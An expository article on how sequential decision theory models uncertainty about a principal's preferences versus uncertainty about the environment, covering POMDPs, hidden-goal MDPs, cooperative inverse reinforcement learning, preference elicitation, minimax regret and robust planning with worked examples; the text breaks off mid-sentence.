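# Uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about the environment in sequential decisions

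## The two kinds of uncertainty and how each is modelled

An agent that acts over many steps for someone else, its principal, can face two kinds of uncertainty. Under environment uncertainty, the agent may not know the current state of the world or how its actions change that state. Under preference uncertainty, it does not know how the principal ranks the possible outcomes. The theory of sequential decisions covers both. In this theory, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and an action can be worth taking solely for what the agent learns from it.

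Buying groceries for another person involves uncertainty about both the environment and the person's preferences. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use the example of a software agent that gathers the ingredients for a cake. The agent does not know what the store has in stock, but it can search the inventory to find out. It also does not know which cake the shopper has in mind, and since searching the inventory won't help with that, it has to ask or watch what the shopper does. The standard model for uncertainty about the environment goes back to the 1960s, and the model for uncertainty about preferences reuses nearly all of it.

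### A known goal in a hidden world

Both models start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, which contains neither unknown. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is a number that measures how good it is to take action a in state s. In that paper, the agent collects this reward for itself. If the agent works for someone else, the principal, R(s, a) measures how good the action is for the principal.

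A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth the best available mix of reward now and value later. An MDP may be full of chance. A robot may try to turn left and overshoot. But the agent knows the odds in advance and sees exactly where it has ended up.

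The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, takes that sight away. It adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Since the agent no longer sees the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

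with the sum this time over the old states s. The sum predicts where the action has led, O weighs each prediction by how well it fits what the agent has just observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief holds everything in the agent's past that matters for its next choice, so the agent can plan over beliefs as an MDP agent plans over states. The reward it expects from action a is Σ b(s) R(s, a).

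Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

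At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening, at −1, is better. More generally, if p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. With a single move left, this beats listening only when p is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85, where opening the right-hand door is still worth only −6.5. A second growl from the left raises p to about 0.97, and opening that door is then worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, p returns to 0.5. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. If the agent hears correctly only 65 per cent of the time, it needs a lead of five.

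Listening does not affect the tiger, but the agent accepts a penalty for it because it expects to choose better afterwards. The size of that expected improvement is the value of information. A POMDP needs no separate machinery for this because it does not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Throughout, the agent is certain that opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100.

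Environment uncertainty also includes cases where the agent fully observes the state but does not know the transition probabilities in T. The agent then usually maintains a belief over possible transition functions and updates it after every transition it observes. Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, one method of this kind, samples a new transition function for each future it simulates. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) point out in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* that it scores all those futures with one fixed reward function.

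### A hidden goal in a visible world

Suppose now that the grocery agent can see every shelf and knows how the checkout works, but does not know what the shopper likes. The reward function can be written as R(s, a; θ), where the reward parameter θ specifies which candidate reward function is the principal's. This parameter can be a single number or an entire shopping list. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a single number, in which p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to a person who needs office supplies, with θ between 0 and 1.

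Adding θ to the state turns this into a POMDP with states (s, θ). The agent observes s but not θ, and its actions change s as before but leave θ fixed. The reward for action a in (s, θ) is R(s, a; θ). The agent knows the function R in full, and θ is the only argument it does not observe.

The agent can learn about θ only from what the principal does. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines a version of the problem in which the principal's actions serve only as information, like growls behind a door. A model of behaviour, π(a | s, θ), gives the probability that a principal with reward parameter θ takes action a in state s. After observing a, the agent multiplies its old belief b(θ) by π(a | s, θ) and rescales. This is the earlier update without the sum, because θ doesn't change, and with a model of the principal in place of the sensor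 model.

The tiger problem can be restated so that the agent is uncertain about a customer's preference instead of the environment. The customer wants one of two sealed boxes, and the agent doesn't know which. Handing over the right box gives a reward of +10, and handing over the wrong one gives −100. Asking the customer gives a reward of −1, and because the telephone line is bad, the agent hears the right answer only 85 per cent of the time. After each delivery a new customer arrives, equally likely to want either box. All the numbers are the same as in the original problem, so the best policy is also the same, which is to keep asking until one box has been named two more times than the other.

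*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) develops a model of this sort at length. It is called a hidden-goal MDP, and Fern and Tadepalli had introduced it in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might want to open. The assistant sees the world and her actions but not the goal, and the two take turns. She follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal and need not be a good one. The model can also be pictured as a collection of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each goal, where the assistant cannot see which one it is in. *NOPA* (2023), a study of home assistants, uses the same setup and classifies it as a mixed-observability MDP, since one component of the state is visible and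 the other is hidden.

Fern and colleagues prove that problems with a hidden goal are no easier than POMDPs in general, even though only the goal is hidden and it does not change until the episode ends. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a deterministic effect. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. For general POMDPs with deterministic effects, the same problem is NP-complete, a class that most computer scientists believe to be easier. The hidden-goal problem remains hard because the person's random choices can reproduce the randomness that the environment no longer has.

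Fern and colleagues call the cases behind this proof pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. They also study an easier class of problems, in which unhelpful assistance does no harm and the person always accepts help that suits her. In this class, the performance gap between an assistant that looks only one step ahead and one that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible goals.

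### When the principal acts with the agent in mind

In a hidden-goal MDP, the person is part of the environment. She acts by a fixed rule, and the assistant uses her actions as evidence about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the person as a second player in a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour. CIRL is the usual formal definition of an assistance game, though *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also traces the idea to Fern's hidden-goal MDPs.

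A CIRL game has a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a transition function that depends on both players' actions, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Both players share a single reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The initial state and θ are drawn at random, and the human observes both while the robot observes only the state. At each step, the players act simultaneously and then observe each other's actions. The human's policy may depend on θ and the whole history, while the robot's policy may depend only on the history.

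Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach, and the office supplies example shows how much this can matter. The human moves first and can make two items in any mixture. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot might conclude that θ is above one half and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint then makes 50 of each, worth 50. A human who ignored the robot would never have a positive reason to make one of each, so that choice can tell the robot that her preference is slight.

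Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two-player problem still reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. But the reduced problem has many more actions, because at each step its single planner must choose a robot action together with a rule for what the human does under every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the human has full information to remove this exponential factor while still finding an optimal solution.

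Fixing the human's policy in advance also simplifies the problem, because finding the robot's best response is then a single-agent POMDP, as Laidlaw and colleagues note. But real principals adapt, which causes a difficulty that Hadfield-Menell's dissertation illustrates with a coffee machine. A customer using the machine for the first time can order a drink or spend five minutes describing her tastes. Describing them is worthwhile only if the machine does not already have that information. Her choice therefore depends on the machine's belief, whereas observations in a standard POMDP depend on the state of the world.

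### The four combinations

Crossing the two unknowns gives four cases, here with the grocery agent in each.

| | Agent knows the preferences | Preferences are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sees the world and knows how it works** | MDP: a fixed list and a store with known stock | Hidden-goal MDP, or assistance game if the principal may teach: known stock, unknown tastes |
| **Part of the world is hidden** | POMDP: a fixed list, unknown stock | POMDP over world and θ together, or partially observable assistance game: unknown stock, unknown tastes |

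Most work on assistance assumes that the world is fully visible and the preferences are unknown. *NOPA* describes full visibility as a common assumption in work on unknown goals, and Ma and colleagues adopt it to concentrate on preferences. Fern and colleagues regard extending this to a hidden world as relatively straightforward. This seems right for the definition, since the belief then ranges over pairs of world state and θ. With 20 possible stock situations and ten possible shopping lists, for example, there are 200 pairs.

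The agent cannot in general update its beliefs about preferences and about the environment separately, though. A shopper who comes back without vanilla may not want vanilla, or may have found the shelf empty. If the agent then learns that the shelf was full, it should become more confident that she doesn't want vanilla, even though it has learned nothing else about her.

### An unknown mushroom

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not always clear. Suppose an agent gathering food in a wood finds an unfamiliar mushroom. In one description, the mushroom has a hidden property, poisonous or not, and the agent knows the reward function, which gives −100 for serving poison and +10 for serving a good meal. In another, nothing about the mushroom is hidden. It is brown with a ring on its stem, but the agent does not know whether the reward for serving brown mushrooms with rings is −100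 or +10. If both descriptions assign the same probabilities to the two possibilities, and the same probabilities to later observations under each possibility, they agree on every belief, expected reward and best action, so the equations cannot be used to determine which description is right.

One could also make the reverse argument, that there is only uncertainty about the environment, some of which is about people. A shopper's dislike of coriander, for example, is a fact about the shopper, and she is part of the world.

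Both points seem correct for a single POMDP that is already specified. They show that the same formula updates beliefs about preferences and beliefs about the environment. The two kinds of uncertainty still differ in where the numbers in that formula come from.

The two kinds of uncertainty often differ in who holds the information. Anyone with a field guide or a laboratory can find out whether a mushroom is poisonous, and the principal may know less about it than others do. In the CIRL definition, however, only the principal observes her own tastes. This gives the agent a reason to consult her in particular and, on some further assumptions, to let her switch it off. It also gives her, unlike the environment, a reason to act informatively. Requiring that the principal know her own tastes would make the definition of preference uncertainty too strict, because people do not always know them.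 *Preference Discovery*, a work in economics, separates learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. It describes a woman who was wrong about celeriac and might never have enjoyed it if nobody had induced her to try some. Before she tried it, neither she nor an assistant would have known her preference.

A deeper difference is in what an agent can learn from evidence. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, an agent with unlimited data can learn the variables of the environment, but it cannot learn the goal without assumptions about how goals produce behaviour. A common assumption makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is what the action is worth to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose a shopper chooses between oat milk and another kind, the one she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other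 0, and the agent starts at even odds. If she takes the oat milk, the agent should be about 95 per cent sure that she prefers it if β is 3, and 73 per cent sure if β is 1. If β is 0, the same choice tells it nothing. A shopper with the opposite taste and a negative β, who tends to pick what she likes less, could make the same purchases indefinitely. Such a shopper is implausible, but the agent can rule her out only by assumption, because no number of purchases would distinguish her from the first.

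*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* gives a more realistic case, in which a person bids for chocolate and six different pairings of preferences with biases all produce the same bids. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories with identical predictions serve equally well, since no data will ever separate them. For an assistant, the difference between the pairings matters because it has to act on one of them or on some mixture, and a bid that reflects a liking for chocolate calls for different help from a bid that reflects a mistake.

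Sensor models need assumptions too. The tiger agent relies on hearing that is right 85 per cent of the time, but someone can check that figure by opening the doors and counting how often the agent heard correctly. It is hard to say what the equivalent check would be for preferences.

An agent that observed the principal's reward after every step could learn unknown preferences by experiment. In the office-supplies example, a robot that made 90 paperclips would observe a reward of 90θ and could divide by 90 to find θ exactly. In CIRL, both players accrue the reward, but the robot's policy takes only the states and actions as input. The robot therefore can't learn whether anyone wants paperclips just by making them, and has to observe the person instead.

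This gives a workable answer for the mushroom. If the agent already knows that its principal does not want to fall ill, whether the mushroom is poisonous is a question about the environment under either description, and a chemical test can settle it. Suppose instead that the mushroom is harmless but tastes strongly of aniseed. The agent can know every fact about the mushroom and still not know whether to pick it, because it does not know whether the principal likes aniseed. To find out, it has to interpret her expression, what she says or what she eats.

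Some uncertainty about people counts as uncertainty about the environment. De Peuter and Kaski study an assistant that only gives advice, for instance on planning a day trip. The person may reject the advice because it does not suit her goal, or because a bias keeps her from seeing that it does. Her bias is part of the environment because advice changes the plan only through her response, but the evidence for it is the same refusals that give evidence of her goal. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot always identify the two together. The assistant keeps beliefs about both, starting from assumed priors and an assumed model of how people respond to advice. In simulations, it did better than an assistant that ignored bias.

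## A delivery robot with an unknown gate or an unknown order

A POMDP handles an unknown gate and an unknown order with the same formulas, but solving a POMDP exactly can take far too long. One shortcut is to replace the unknown quantity with its average and plan as if the average were the true value. In the two small problems below, this shortcut fails for the gate but works for the order, provided the robot can't learn more about the order.

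### The gate

A robot can earn a reward of 10 by carrying a parcel through a gate and coming back. The gate has to open twice, once each way, and if it stays shut either time the robot earns nothing. At each attempt, the gate opens with probability 0.9 if it is reliable and 0.1 if it is faulty, and the robot considers the two cases equally likely. The robot could instead do a nearby job for a sure reward of 3, but it has to choose before trying the gate.

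A reliable gate opens twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a faulty one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average of the two is 0.41, so the trip is worth 4.1 and the robot should make it. A robot that takes the shortcut of averaging the gates first gets a probability of 0.5 for each opening, and so 0.25 for two. It values the trip at 2.5 and takes the job instead, which lowers its expected reward by 1.1.

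The shortcut fails because the robot meets the same gate twice. A gate that has opened once is probably the reliable one. The robot's belief in a reliable gate should rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first opening, and the probability of a second opening is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Half of 0.82 is 0.41. The average model leaves the second probability at 0.5, as if the first opening carried no information. If p is the gate's chance of opening, then

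E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p),

and the variance of p, which is 0.16 here, is exactly what the average model leaves out. The gap widens on longer journeys. If the robot had to pass the gate four times, the trip would be worth about 3.3, and the average model would put it at about 0.6.

The average model would be right if the robot needed only a single opening, or if it had to pass two gates whose conditions were independent. But the model can also overestimate the chance of getting through. Suppose the route leads through two gates and the robot knows that exactly one of them is faulty. The probability that both open is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the average model still gives 0.25. So the robot can't correct the model's error by always adding a little to the estimate.

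### The order

Now the robot knows the building perfectly and has to bring its principal a drink. She wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −10, and water is worth 4 either way. The robot can also ask her first. She answers truthfully, but asking subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| The robot | She wants coffee (0.6) | She wants tea (0.4) | Expected reward |
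|---|---|---|---|
| brings coffee | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| brings tea | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| brings water | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| asks, then brings what she names | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the robot can't ask, it should bring water. The shortcut of averaging the two reward functions gives the same answer. In the average, coffee is worth 2, tea −2 and water 4, so a robot that treats this average as the true reward function brings water and correctly expects 4.

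### Why the average works for rewards

This holds beyond drinks, and the reason lies in how a policy's value depends on its parts. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then

V = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a).

The visit counts μ depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. For a fixed policy in a known world, V is therefore linear in R, so the value under an average of two reward functions is the average of the values under each.

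Transition probabilities enter differently. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and V and R are now lists with one entry per state, then

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + γ³T³R + …,

which adds up to (I − γT)⁻¹R. The matrix T appears in squares, cubes and higher powers because the agent passes through the same world again and again. The gate's p² is one such term. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, traces most of the difference in difficulty between uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions to this fact.

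Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) bases a planning method on linearity. The learner watches an expert and updates a prior over reward functions using the exp(βQ) rule from the previous section. Several reward functions usually remain plausible. In the paper's example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which it may move at random to two others, and a high reward at any of the three would explain this behavior.

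Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent can compute the mean reward function and solve one ordinary MDP, instead of weighing each policy against thousands of candidate reward functions. For a fixed policy, the expected value is E[μ · R] = μ · E[R], so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest expected value. It also has the lowest expected loss compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, since the value that such an agent would reach does not depend on the policy chosen. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, policies found this way lost less than those of an earlier algorithm that settled on a single reward function.

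The theorem as printed is slightly too broad. It covers a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states. The argument is sound for one starting state or for the sum over several, but it can fail if the agent cares about the largest loss. That depends on which losses occur under the same reward function, and the mean does not contain this information.

The result also requires an agent that maximises expected total reward. A risk-averse agent, like the planners in a later section that guard against misread rewards, has to know more than the mean. The agent must know the transition probabilities, or at least its uncertainty about the world must be independent of its uncertainty about the principal. The candidate reward functions must share a common scale, and the agent must receive no further evidence about the reward parameter θ while it can still act on that evidence.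 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, generalise the method and satisfy the last condition, because their learner works from behaviour it has already observed. They leave the choice of what to ask to other work.

### What a question changes

The option of asking violates the condition about further evidence. A robot that plans with the mean reward will never ask, because in its model coffee is worth 2 whatever she says, and a question only subtracts 1. The mean reward also gives the wrong value for the plan of asking and then bringing what she names. The robot would bring coffee 60 per cent of the time and tea 40 per cent, so the plan would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) − 1 = −0.6, when it is really worth 9.

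The visit counts are no longer the same for both tastes. The robot brings coffee exactly when coffee is worth 10, so μ and R both depend on θ, and the mean of their product is no longer the product of their means. The same problem arose with the gate, where the second factor came from the robot having to pass the gate twice. Here it comes from the answer, which makes the robot's behaviour depend on θ.

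Asking the question raises the expected reward from 4 to 10 before its cost is subtracted, so the question is worth 6 and the robot should ask whenever asking costs less than that. A more confident robot has less to gain. If it were 95 per cent sure that the order was coffee, bringing coffee at once would be worth 9, the same as asking after its cost is subtracted.

Information has value in the gate problem too. If the robot could try the gate once, without penalty, before choosing between the trip and the job, it could base its choice on the result. If the gate opened, the trip would be worth 7.3. If it stayed shut, the trip would be worth 0.9, and the robot would take the job, which is worth 3. The two results are equally likely, so the robot could expect (7.3 + 3)/2 = 5.15, instead of 4.1 without the test. Averaging again hides this value, because a robot convinced that the gate opens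 half the time would see no reason to test it.

### A tea drinker who cares five times as much

The figure of 4 for water hides an assumption. Suppose the principal, if she is a tea drinker, cares five times as much about everything, so that tea is worth 50 to her, coffee −50 and water 20. Her numbers as a coffee drinker stay the same. Without a question, the expected rewards become:

- coffee: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14
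- water: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4
- tea: −0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 14

The best choice has moved from water to tea, although the new numbers describe the same tastes. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number does not change what she would choose, even between gambles. The multiplier matters only when the robot adds up utilities from two different reward functions. The robot should bring coffee if the multiplier is below about 0.64, water if it is between 0.64 and 3.5, and tea if it is above 3.5. The principal's choices cannot reveal which multiplier is right. Adding a constant to the tea drinker's utilities does not change the best choice, because it raises the expected utility of all three drinks equally.

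Probabilities have no such free scale. We can't multiply the gate's 0.9 by five, and we can check that number by counting how often the gate opens. Multiplying every reward in the gate problem by five would raise the reward for the sure job to 15 but leave the choice unchanged, because one reward function applies to both kinds of gate.

The multiplier affects the robot's choice as a change in its beliefs would. A multiplier of five has the same effect as changing the odds from 3 to 2 for coffee to 10 to 3 for tea. An observer who sees the robot bring tea can't tell whether it thinks tea is likely or thinks tea drinkers care a great deal. If the robot serves many people, it can at least check how likely tea is by counting orders.

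Watching the principal's choices doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either. The exp(βQ) rule depends only on the product of β and Q, so a principal with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave just like one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. In Ramachandran and Amir's method, the prior sets the scale, for instance by confining every reward to a fixed range.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets every user's best outcome at 1 and her worst at 0. This puts water at 0.7 for both tastes and makes it the best choice again. But using this scale means assuming that getting the favourite drink instead of the worst one matters equally under both tastes. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that averaging over utility functions needs some such calibration, and suggests that a worried reader treat the utilities as expected amounts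 of money. Using money seems reasonable for one person with two possible tastes, because she is equally rich in both cases. It is harder to defend for comparisons between people, since a rich customer may offer more than a poorer one for a drink she cares less about.

The scale matters much less if the robot can ask her what she wants, because once she has answered, it no longer has to weigh the wishes of a possible coffee drinker against those of a possible tea drinker. If the penalty for asking grows with her other utilities, asking remains the best choice for every multiplier from about 0.08 to 28.5.

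### Choosing what to ask

The robot would learn less from most questions than from "coffee or tea?", and it may have many to choose from. Boutilier points out that utility functions vary widely between users even where the system's dynamics stay fixed, so a system has to repeat the questioning for each new user. He treats the choice of questions as a POMDP.

The user's utility function u replaces θ as the fixed hidden state. The system can either ask the user a question, which incurs a penalty, or make a decision, such as bringing a particular drink, which ends the process and yields its expected utility under u. The system is given the probability of each outcome after each decision, so it is uncertain only about preferences. The problem has several steps only because the system can ask several questions before it decides.

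Boutilier concentrates on standard gamble queries, in which the user compares a certain outcome with a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The robot might offer the principal a choice between water and a ticket that brings her favourite drink with probability 0.6 and her least favourite otherwise. Since water is at 0.7 on her scale, she should take the water. If the probability of her favourite drink were 0.8, she should take the ticket. The robot learns from each answer whether the value of water lies above or below l, with some allowance for mistaken answers. It can't learn the multiplier in the tea example from standard gambles, because a tea drinker who cares five times as much gives the same answers.

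Boutilier objects that a robot can undervalue information that helps only after several questions if it always asks the question that would most improve its next decision, and stops when no single question would improve it enough to justify asking. In the drinks example, suppose the principal's answer to "coffee or tea?" reaches the robot correctly only 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot should prefer coffee to water only when it is more than 70 per cent sure of coffee. It starts at 60 per cent, and hearing "coffee" once raises this to 69, while hearing "tea" once lowers it to 50. No single answer can change its choice of water, so a robot that looks one question ahead never asks. But after hearing "coffee" twice, which happens with probability 0.28, it would be 77 per cent sure, and the expected reward for coffee would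 be about 5.4. If the robot chooses water in all other cases, asking two questions raises the expected reward by 0.4, before subtracting 0.2 for the questions.

A planner that looks further ahead finds such sequences, but it needs a lot of computation because both u and the lottery probability l vary continuously. Boutilier represents the belief as a mixture of simple distributions, such as uniform ones. An answer about l splits each component in two at l and changes the weights of the parts. The number of components therefore doubles with every answer, and the system occasionally has to fit a smaller mixture. It learns approximate values for the different query types in advance so that it can respond quickly during the conversation.

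### Planning without the 0.6 and the 0.4

So far the robot has known how likely each taste is. If nobody can supply those probabilities, it can compare the drinks by regret, which is the difference between the best reward possible under the principal's true taste and the reward the robot gets. Coffee has a regret of 0 if she wants coffee and 20 if she wants tea, and tea has the reverse. Water has a regret of 6 in both cases. The minimax-regret choice is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which here is water. Tossing a coin between coffee and tea would give an expected regret of 10 under either taste, which is worse than water's 6.

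The older maximin rule picks the drink with the best worst case, and it also picks water. Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when every available drink has low value under one of the tastes. Suppose the robot can bring only coffee or water, that coffee is worth 10 under one taste and 0 under the other, and that water is worth 1 under both. Maximin picks water because it is always worth 1. Minimax regret picks coffee because it is at most 1 worse than the best choice, while water can be 9 worse.

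Minimax regret needs no prior, but it still depends on how the utilities are scaled. If the tea drinker's utilities are five times larger, the largest regret is 100 for coffee, 30 for water and 20 for tea, so the minimax-regret choice among the three drinks becomes tea, as the expected-reward choice did.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), apply minimax regret to problems with many steps. They start with upper and lower bounds on the reward of every state-action pair. One program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of possible reward functions, each paired with its best policy. A second program searches for the reward function under which the chosen policy has the most regret. If that regret is larger than the first program found, the new reward function is added to the list and the process repeats.

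The programs have to hold the reward function fixed over the whole run. If they worked backwards one step at a time, as MDP solvers usually do, their imagined opponent could have the principal prefer coffee at one step and tea at the next. Keeping her preferences consistent takes a lot of computation, so the exact method was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation of the second program gave minimax regret with an average error well under 10 per cent.

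Regan and Boutilier's system reduces regret by asking bound queries such as "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint between the current bounds. These need only a yes or no answer, which they consider less demanding than asking for the number itself. The simpler of two ways to choose a query is to pick the state-action pair with the widest gap between its bounds. The other weights each gap by how often the pair is visited by the current policy or by the rival policy used to measure its regret. It therefore avoids asking about rewards that neither policy is likely to collect.

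Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, five actions and so 50 unknown rewards. The system used visit counts to choose its queries, and found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries on average and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It never asked about most of the state-action pairs, and at the end the gaps between the bounds still totalled 67.8 per cent of their original sum. Always asking about the widest gap cut that to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly, because learning the few rewards that affected the choice of policy was more useful than learning more about the reward function in general.

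A second test used a computer system that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes, a problem with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, and the queries covered only 12 per cent of the pairs, compared with just over 68 per cent when maximin policies guided them. In the random MDPs, the regret-based method achieved better worst-case values than the methods designed to maximise them, except at the start, because its queries were more useful. In all these tests, a simulated user who knew the true reward of every pair answered without error. The tests did not measure how well people can answer bound queries, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for later work.

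Minimax regret is hard to compute, even though a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. For a fixed reward function, regret is the value of the best rival policy minus the value of the agent's own. The imagined opponent chooses both the rewards and the rival policy, so regret includes the product of the rewards and the rival's visit counts and is not linear in the opponent's choices. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

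Oh and Kim's own algorithm lists all the policies that are best for some possible reward function, since the rival must be one of them. In the drinks example, if the reward function is a mixture of the coffee drinker's and the tea drinker's original ones, coffee is best when the coffee drinker's share is above 0.7, tea when it is below 0.3, and water in between. Each of these ranges is a region of the space of rewards with its own best policy, and the algorithm moves from one region to the next until it has found them all. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the number of regions can be very large.

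### Guarding against a bad gate or a bad guess

Robust planning applies the maximin rule over many steps. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across a set of possible models is highest. In the gate problem, the worst gate makes the trip worth 0.1, so a robust robot takes the sure 3. A robot that plans with the average model makes the same choice because it misestimates the probability, whereas the robust robot is guarding against a faulty gate.

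If only the rewards are uncertain, robust planning remains manageable because the expected return μ · R is linear in the visit counts μ. Given a finite list of candidate reward functions, a linear program can choose μ to maximise a number t, subject to μ · R being at least t for every R on the list. Grand-Clément shows that an optimal robust policy need not depend on the agent's history, though it may need to randomise.

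When transitions are uncertain, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the only reward is at the starting state and an opponent chooses the transitions to keep the agent away from it. The opponent's best strategy is to lead the agent around a circuit that visits every other state exactly once before returning, if one exists. An algorithm that computes the worst-case value could therefore also be used to decide whether such a circuit exists, a problem known to be NP-hard.

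The usual remedy is to assume that the set of possible models is rectangular. In the simplest version, the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. The planner can then find the worst case by solving small problems one at a time. But this can make the robot far too pessimistic. Suppose two gates stand side by side, either one leads to the customer, and the robot knows that exactly one is faulty. If it tries both, at least one opens with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, whichever one is faulty. A rectangular set would also allow both to be faulty, which would lower the worst-case probability to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. For a delivery worth 10, the robot's worst-case expected value would be 1.9 instead of 9.1, so it would choose the sure job worth 3.

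The robot sees whether a gate opens, so it can correct its behaviour as it goes. Grand-Clément describes a problem where one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule guarantees a discounted return of about 2.4. An agent that chooses at random once, sees where it ends up and then acts on what it saw guarantees about 4.3.

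In the matching problem with unknown rewards, one of two actions earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. As in CIRL, the agent does not observe its rewards, so it can never learn which action earns 1. It does best by choosing at random at every step, which is worth 5. If it could see its rewards, it would know the right action after one step and could guarantee 9.5. Regan and Boutilier call the idea that an agent can observe the user's reward "a convenient fiction", true only where success is simple and objective to measure.

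Planning for the worst model may be more cautious than the principal wants. The percentile criterion instead selects the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent. At that level, coffee guarantees only −10 and water 4, so the robot brings water. At 60 per cent, coffee guarantees 10, so the robot brings coffee, although coffee's expected reward is only 2. The criterion does not account for how bad the remaining 40 per cent of cases are.

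Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, cite Delage and Mannor's 2010 result that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general. They approximate it for uncertain transitions by building a rectangular set that contains the true model with the desired probability, then planning for the worst model in the set. The shape of the set can greatly affect the guaranteed return. In one of their examples, an action usually leads to one of two outcomes worth 0.25 and occasionally to a third worth −1. At 80 per cent confidence, a standard set guarantees a return of −0.06, while a set of about the same volume, but narrower in the direction that affects the return, guarantees 0.16.

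Delage and Mannor also identified a case with uncertain rewards that a planner can solve efficiently, and linearity explains why. Suppose the transition probabilities are known and the unknown rewards follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. For any policy, the return μ · R is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, and the return that the policy reaches with 95 per cent confidence is

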